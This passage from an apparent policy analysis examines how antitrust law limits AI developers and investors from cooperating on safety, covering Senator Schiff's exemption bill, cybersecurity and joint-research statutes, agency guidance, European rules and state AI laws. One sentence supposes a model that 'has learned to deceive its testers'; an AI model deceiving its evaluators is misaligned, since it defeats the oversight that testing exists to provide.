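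The funds would have most trouble with the bill's exclusive-purpose requirement, because a plaintiff would quote memos saying that safety protects returns. They could answer that protecting returns was their motive for reducing the risk and not a separate purpose, but no court has considered that argument. Courts also read antitrust exemptions narrowly, and Senator Adam Schiff's office, in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), describes this one as a way for AI labs and security researchers to work together. Because the bill requires at least two parties, it would not help a single manager accused under Section 7 of misusing its own shares.

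The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5105 (119th)*, 2026). Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in a version of the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

### Older exemptions for cybersecurity and joint research

Schiff's bill copies much of its approach from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets private organisations exchange information about cyber threats and defences without antitrust liability. Under the 2015 law, a developer that spots hackers trying to steal its models can warn its competitors, but it gets no clear protection for telling them that a model has learned to deceive its testers. The law is almost useless to shareholders, who seldom have threat data to share.

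The law's future has also been uncertain. In February 2026, Congress renewed it only until the end of September, Cybersecurity Dive reported. A draft AI bill discussed in June would have extended it through fiscal 2035, according to ArcaMax. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill on frontier AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists neither that extension nor an antitrust exemption.

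The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research ventures under the rule of reason. Partners who notify the government pay only actual damages if they lose, not triple. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not cover the six-month freeze in the earlier example. If it did, notifying the government would reduce a customer's claim from $232,000 to $77,000. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that Congress extend the act to pauses triggered by a specific danger, provided that they are temporary and open to review. Adding the same limits to Schiff's bill would improve it.

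Congress extended the act in 2004 to bodies that write standards through open and balanced procedures, but not to the companies that take part. Investors could pay such a body to write a safety test. The act would give the body some protection, but it would not protect the investors if they then agreed to force the test on developers.

### Whether antitrust law is the real obstacle

Supporters of an exemption say that uncertainty about antitrust law does as much harm as the law itself. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that company lawyers cannot safely let researchers call their counterparts at a competitor, even about an urgent danger. Its main example is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another developer's model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all reported large-scale distillation of their models by Chinese labs.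 Yet the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter it.

The article was written by people who helped develop the proposal, and it concedes that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the companies from cooperating. A company that doesn't want to help its competitors can cite antitrust risk as its reason. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, which supports the bill, said that an exemption would take away companies' excuse for staying silent. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption, but only models they had already released. Felstead suspects that antitrust fears kept them from going further.

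The fear became more reasonable in September 2026, when a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming their paying subscribers (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, 2026). The accusation is unproven, but it shows that a public debate about slowing down can lead to an expensive case.

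Critics suspect that AI companies want protection from competition. After Anthropic's chief executive called for permission to coordinate a slower pace, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said, as a personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration has called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

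The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts for their views in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another warned that technology could soon make rules written by Congress obsolete, whereas agencies can easily revise guidance. A third thought that frontier AI needs regulation in advance, because developers have shown that they lack the incentive to protect the public.

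These objections are much stronger against joint delays than against sharing information. A warning about a security flaw, for example, deprives customers of nothing, but a secret delay with no end date could deprive them of a great deal. Such a delay would also suit the leading developers if it saved them money. An exemption for delays would be easier to defend if it required public reasons and expired unless an independent body renewed it.

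### American guidance and review letters

From 2000 until December 2024, developers could consult joint guidelines from the FTC and the Justice Department on working with competitors. The guidelines offered two "safety zones", one for partners who together held no more than 20% of a market and another for joint research where at least three independent research efforts remained outside. The largest AI developers would have struggled to qualify for the first, but some joint safety research might have qualified for the second. The agencies withdrew the guidelines, saying they no longer gave reliable advice, and did not replace them. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal.

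On February 23, 2026, the agencies asked the public what new guidance should cover, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. The Federal Trade Commission listed data sharing, algorithmic pricing and joint licensing among the possible topics. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged the agencies to address AI safety and security, as did the research organisation RAND and several others. The agencies had issued nothing on AI security when Just Security published its article, after Schiff introduced the bill. The Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance in November.

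A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Just Security objects that these reviews often take months, but they can be faster. In the spring of 2020, both agencies promised to answer within seven days on urgent projects to fight the coronavirus.

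Shareholders can use this procedure too. An investor group could submit the exact text of a letter to developers, its rules for meetings and a promise that each member will vote independently. A favourable reply would be good evidence that the group had been cautious, but it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. The department can also withdraw a reply, as it did with its 1987 letter on the proxy adviser ISS. New guidelines on competitors would help investors less, because they would probably include little about shareholders pressing an industry in which they sell nothing. The agencies' statement in the coal case is still the closest thing investors have to guidance.

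### British and European guidance

Britain and the European Union give more help to companies that cooperate for a public benefit, mainly on the environment. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority published guidance on green agreements in October 2023. When competitors cooperate to fight climate change, the authority will count the benefits to all British consumers, not just those who buy the product. It invites companies to discuss their plans in advance and has promised not to fine those who do so openly and follow its advice. It also thinks shareholders of a single company are unlikely to harm competition by agreeing to support greener policies there. The guidance gives less assurance to investors who press several competitors at once, and it does not cover broader social goals such as AI safety.

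The European Commission's guidelines, from June 2023, define sustainability more broadly, to include social development and human rights. They set out six conditions under which competitors can adopt a common standard with little risk:

- The process is open and transparent.
- Nobody has to join.
- Members may go further than the standard requires.
- They share no more sensitive information than necessary.
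- Outsiders can use the standard on fair terms.
- The standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or else the members have no more than 20% of the market.

An AI safety test that developers could adopt voluntarily and exceed might meet all six conditions. A test that investors forced on every developer would fail the second. It is also unclear whether the Commission would treat protection against AI disasters as a sustainability goal.

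If an agreement does restrict competition, the Commission normally counts only the part of the benefit to society that goes to the product's customers. Suppose a safety test costs AI customers $10 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm, spread evenly across a population in which half the people are customers. The Commission could count $50 million, enough to outweigh the cost. The British regulator would count all $100 million if its climate approach applied to AI. An American court following *Professional Engineers* might count none of it.

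Neither set of guidance would protect an investor from a lawsuit in Texas. An investor group could still follow the European conditions, because an open process and freedom to exceed the standard would also help its defence in an American court.

### Asking for a public standard

Investors have much broader protection when they ask a government to act. In 1961 trucking companies lost a Supreme Court case in which they accused railways of running a deceptive publicity campaign to win laws against trucking. The Court held that the antitrust laws do not apply to attempts to influence legislation, even when the aim is to hurt a competitor. Later decisions extended the rule to lobbying officials and going to court. The main exception is for shams, such as filing baseless objections to every licence application a competitor makes, just to cause delay. The rule covers shareholders as fully as developers,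 so a hundred funds could jointly ask Congress to require outside tests.

A government's informal approval offers much less protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by saying that federal officials had known about it and tacitly approved. This matters for AI because much of federal AI policy is voluntary. Through an executive order, the government asks developers to give it 30 days to review a frontier model before release, Just Security reports. If several developers agreed to wait 90 days, officials might welcome the agreement, but their approval would not make it legal. A binding law would largely solve the problem, as Felstead points out, because companies that obey the law are not conspiring.

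Investors can already replace some of their private demands with a joint request that AI developers obey state law, which adds no restriction of the investors' own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from the start of 2027, with incident reports due within 72 hours. An Illinois law will add annual independent audits from 2028.

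Investors would lose that advantage if they asked for more than the law requires. If they demanded the Illinois audits in 2027, or from a start-up too small for the law to cover, they would again be asking for a private standard. The laws also leave each developer to write much of its own framework, so they do not create a common test. If one developer promises to test for biological weapons risks before every release and another promises less, investors can ask each to keep its own promise but cannot use the law to make the second match the first. This limits investors' influence, but a plaintiff would find it hard to describe different demands at different companies as a plan to stop those companies competing.

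Federal law may replace the state rules. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in these areas, but would itself require published frameworks and annual audits. The largest developers would also need a government-licensed outside verifier. These requirements would give investors a more demanding standard to cite than the state laws do. The bill was pending in a House committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

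Anthropic has circulated a draft AI bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writes that it would let outside evaluators certify themselves and would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for them. Anthropic has said it will revise the part that overrides state laws. Investors could jointly lobby for a stronger bill with very little antitrust risk.

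### What investors can do on their own

The safest practice is for each manager to decide alone, ideally under a voting policy it published before the dispute began, and to keep a truthful record of its reasons.

Investors who decide alone have less influence because they don't combine their votes. Ten funds with 2% of the votes each can offer a company 20% if they act together, but only 2% each if they bargain alone. Giving up a shared voting plan would reduce their influence only a little at Meta and Alphabet, where the founders can outvote everyone else. It would reduce it more at Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, where a large block of opposition could threaten a director.

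Investors can recover some of this influence without agreeing on anything. Norway's sovereign wealth fund announces most of its votes five days before a shareholder meeting and explains its votes against management, so other investors can read its reasons and decide for themselves. Funds can also consult the same public ratings of AI developers' safety practices. The Justice Department has said that following a proxy adviser's recommendation raises no competition concern by itself, and following a published safety rating is similar. The risk returns if the funds help set the rating or promise one another to follow it.

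Investors give up much less by leaving future output out of disclosure requests. They can still ask which dangerous abilities a developer tested for, who did the testing, what incidents occurred and whether the developer followed its framework. They should also keep what one developer tells them privately out of meetings with its competitors. Investors whose real aim is to slow development give up more, because they would have to stop asking developers for this together and ask the government instead.

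A manager could further reduce its antitrust risk by accepting something like Vanguard's passivity commitments, but it could then hardly urge a developer to adopt a particular safety test. Few investors who care about AI risk would accept that limit voluntarily.

Letting clients choose how their shares are voted is less drastic but changes little at present. If a manager holds 8% of a company and clients who own 2% of that stake choose their own voting policy, the manager still votes 7.84%. If many more clients did this, it would weaken the claim that a few managers control an industry. It would also spread the votes that safety campaigners want to win across clients, many of whom may choose to vote with management.
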